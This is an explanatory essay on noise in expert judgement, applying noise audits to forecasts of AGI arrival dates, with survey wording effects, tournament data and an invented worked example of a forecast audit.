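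Noise has several components, which *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for cancer doctors, sets out in a second equation:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from consistent differences between people, as when one forecaster gives later dates than another for every milestone. Pattern noise comes from different reactions to particular cases. Two forecasters might give the same dates on average, but one expects household robots early and AI scientists late, while the other expects the reverse. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, in which one person's answers vary for passing reasons such as tiredness. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman gives the example of judges whose sentences vary with the temperature outside.

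### The insurance audit

Kahneman became interested in noise after an insurance company asked its underwriters to set premiums for identical files and he saw how much their answers differed. As he explains in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), the auditors took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. If one underwriter sets $8,000 and another $14,000, they differ by $6,000 on an average of $11,000, or about 55%.

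That was also the median difference the audit found, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median difference was 43%. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

The auditors could measure noise without knowing the right premium because, as Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, if the judgements vary, the errors must vary too. Measuring bias does require knowing the outcome, because bias is the average error. The audit is therefore attractive for AGI, since people can measure the noise in today's forecasts without waiting decades to learn who was right.

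For AGI, the percentage difference between forecasts has to be calculated from the number of years until it arrives, because the dates 2030 and 2060 differ by only 1.5%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, one group estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years. If the answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a typical pair of researchers differed by about 85%. This is more than the underwriters' 55%, but the researchers' differences include more than noise because, unlike the underwriters, they hadn't all read the same file.

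### Noise in a forecasting tournament

Noise also caused much of the error in the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast geopolitical events. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) divided the project's errors into bias, noise and missing information.

They illustrate the difference with a forecaster who has to give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. Without further information, the answer is 25%. A forecaster who knows how the first toss landed will say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails, and this variation is useful because it is correlated with the outcome. Someone who has mistaken an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 50% or 0%, but that variation is noise. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias.

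Satopää and his colleagues analyzed the forecasts people held 30 days before the answer was known, on yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days. They measured error with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Removing all noise would have cut the error by roughly 50%, while removing bias or supplying the missing information would each have cut it by roughly 25%. The table shows where the actual improvements came from, as percentages of the comparison group's Brier score.

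| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals against untrained ones | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained teams against trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

The first row is surprising because the training was meant to reduce bias, but nearly all of its benefit came from reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues think the training's advice to start from a base rate may have made forecasts steadier. If so, a reference class can help even when it isn't quite the right one, as long as everyone starts from the same one. AGI forecasters would get little of this benefit if they each chose from classes whose dates range from 2028 to 2096.

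The shares probably don't apply to AGI. The model counts overconfidence as noise, which makes the noise share larger than under some other definitions. It used 87 to 191 questions for each comparison, and its authors warn that separating noise from bias for a single event is "difficult, arguably impossible". Bias may well matter more for AI, since forecasters in 2021 and 2022 mostly erred in the same direction.

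### How wording changes AI researchers' answers

The 2023 survey comes closest to an audit of AGI dates because it randomly assigned researchers different versions of nearly the same question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

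The questionnaire told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69-year gap shouldn't be a matter of definition, although Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as also requiring economic deployment. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should be able to do every job, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. One possibility is that the people asked about occupations had to begin by dating the automation of four particular jobs, including surgeon, and thinking of a job that would be among the last to go. Another is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

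Answers also depended on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until the chance of reaching the milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent person would give matching answers to both versions. But on the question about tasks, asking only for years would have put the 50% date at 2040, 17 years away, while asking only for probabilities would have put it at 2057, 34 years away.

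This effect is well established. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 and found that asking for years made the expected wait 57% shorter (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). AI Impacts (2017) reports the same effect among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so it isn't limited to AI experts. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which describes the 2016 version of the survey, averages the two.

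Wording can have much larger effects on small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes a survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, and 750,000 times lower when they gave a "1 in X" chance after seeing examples of other probabilities. The examples may have changed people's opinions as well as how they expressed them, so an audit should test one change of wording at a time.

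Analysts' choices add more variation. Adamczewski gave the questions about tasks and occupations equal weight, combined the answers with a median instead of a mean, and got 2073, so one survey has produced three headline dates: 2047, 2073 and 2116. He also found that the middle half of researchers gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. He notes that this range is so wide partly because people's answers depend on the wording, not just because researchers disagree, and that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

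### Asking the same people again

Asking people the same question again can reveal occasion noise, but the gap between surveys in existing studies was too long to isolate it. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of 49 researchers who were surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. The year in which their combined forecast reached 50% moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could easily be due to chance, and some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons.

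A newer panel has the same problem over a shorter period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale, and again nine months later. The average rating rose. About 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. It seems unlikely that so many people had good reasons to move in opposite directions after the same nine months of news, but without knowing their reasons we can't tell how much of the movement was noise.

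The panel's AGI dates show that a difference in the question can easily look like a difference of opinion. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts see a 50% chance of AGI moves to roughly 2057. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel also has to agree that it exists.

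By contrast, respondents to the survey about AI progress in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines as better than humans at every cognitive task, and 90% expected it by 2040. This standard is stricter than the panel's, yet the median date is twenty years earlier. The difference probably has more to do with who answered than with the definition. Epoch AI loosely describes the respondents as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety.

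### What an audit should not count as noise

Two forecasters who mean different things by AGI can give different dates and both be right. They may also disagree because one works inside an AI company and knows results that outsiders haven't seen. Giving forecasters the same definition and the same evidence removes the first difference and most of the second.

Differences in world view are harder to deal with. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. An insurance company can call differences between its underwriters noise because it wants any two of them to set the same premium. AGI forecasters have no duty to agree. One may think test scores measure what matters while another doesn't, and both can defend their view.

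The auditor can separate differences in world view from noise by asking each forecaster which premise matters most to their date, then asking everyone to forecast again as if that premise were true. If the dates converge, the premise explains the original gap. If they stay apart, the forecasters either disagree about something else or habitually give earlier or later dates. The auditor can't tell which until someone names another premise to test.

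### An audit for AGI dates

The auditor first needs a stricter definition of AGI than "virtually any cognitive task", because forecasters could interpret "virtually" differently. The definition should specify the share of tasks, the permitted cost and who decides whether a system qualifies. The question must also let forecasters answer that AGI will never arrive.

Each forecaster then receives the same evidence file, with nothing added after a stated date. People who disagree about AGI should choose its contents together, since a one-sided file could make everyone agree for the wrong reason. Forecasters can't forget what they already know, so they should list any facts they used from outside the file.

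Forecasters in a noise audit must answer before discussing the question. McKinsey Quarterly quotes Sibony's example of three colleagues forecasting inflation, who will drift towards the boss's figure if the boss speaks first. Many AGI forecasters have already read one another's dates, so even their private answers won't be fully independent, and the audit will probably find less noise than it would if they were.

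Finally, each person answers more than one wording of the question, and does so again a few weeks later with the same file. A forecaster whose date is well known will remember it, so the auditor should mix the question with others about different milestones and years. The audit needs several milestones anyway, because the auditor can't separate level noise from pattern noise with only one.

The table gives an invented example with four forecasters and one milestone. Each figure is the number of years within which a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The auditor calculated this figure from the forecasters' answers when the question asked for probabilities.

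| Forecaster | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities | Asked for years again | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Chloe | 12 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Dev | 20 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Average | 11 | 19.5 | 11.5 | 14 |

The variance of the twelve answers, their average squared distance from the mean of 14, is 76. Differences between the four forecasters' own averages account for 56 of this. The other 20 is noise, because it comes from forecasters giving inconsistent answers when neither the definition nor the evidence had changed. About 15 of the 20 comes from differences between the column averages, mainly because everyone gave longer waits when asked for probabilities. The remaining 5 comes from changes that varied from person to person.

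Suppose Dev gives late dates because he doubts that AI will do as well on real work as it does on tests. The other three already expect it will. When Dev is asked to assume they are right, he lowers his average from 26 years to 14, and the variance between forecasters falls from 56 to 11. His doubt therefore explains 45 of the total variance of 76. The remaining 11 could be level noise or another, unidentified disagreement. So in this example, noise makes up between 26% (20 of 76) and 41% (31 of 76) of the variance.

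The auditor could then try to reduce the noise. Sibony says people agree more when they compare two things than when they rate each one on an absolute scale. Forecasters might therefore agree more about whether AI will run a company before it runs a building site than about the year it will do either.

### Why averaging leaves shared bias

The simplest way to reduce noise is to average independent forecasts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If n people's errors are independent apart from a bias they all share, the expected squared error of their average is

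bias² + noise²/n

Quadrupling the number of forecasters halves the noise in their average but leaves the bias unchanged. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found this pattern in geopolitical tournaments, where simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and made better use of information.

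If AGI arrived five years after the invented audit, the average forecast of 14 years would be nine years too long. The mean squared error of the twelve answers would be 157, of which 81 is bias and 76 is noise. Averaging the answers would remove the noise but not the bias. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly found that taking the median made forecasts much more accurate overall, although most participants had underestimated AI.

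Averaging doesn't remove the shared effect of wording either. If a survey asks everyone for probabilities and that wording makes the forecast dates too late, adding respondents won't correct the error. Using both wordings reduces the error, but the average is still wrong if only one of them gives the right date.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend noise audits as one remedy for uniqueness bias, but they also argue that this bias isn't noise, because it makes people underestimate risk rather than err equally in both directions. A team whose members all think their project is unique could easily pass a noise audit, as Kahneman's textbook team would have.

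One remedy is to recruit forecasters with different outlooks, in the hope that their biases partly cancel. But the average then depends on how many come from each group. If half of them say 2030 and half say 2050, the average is 2040. If three quarters say 2030 and the rest say 2050, it is 2035. The organiser can't use an audit to find out which mix is right.
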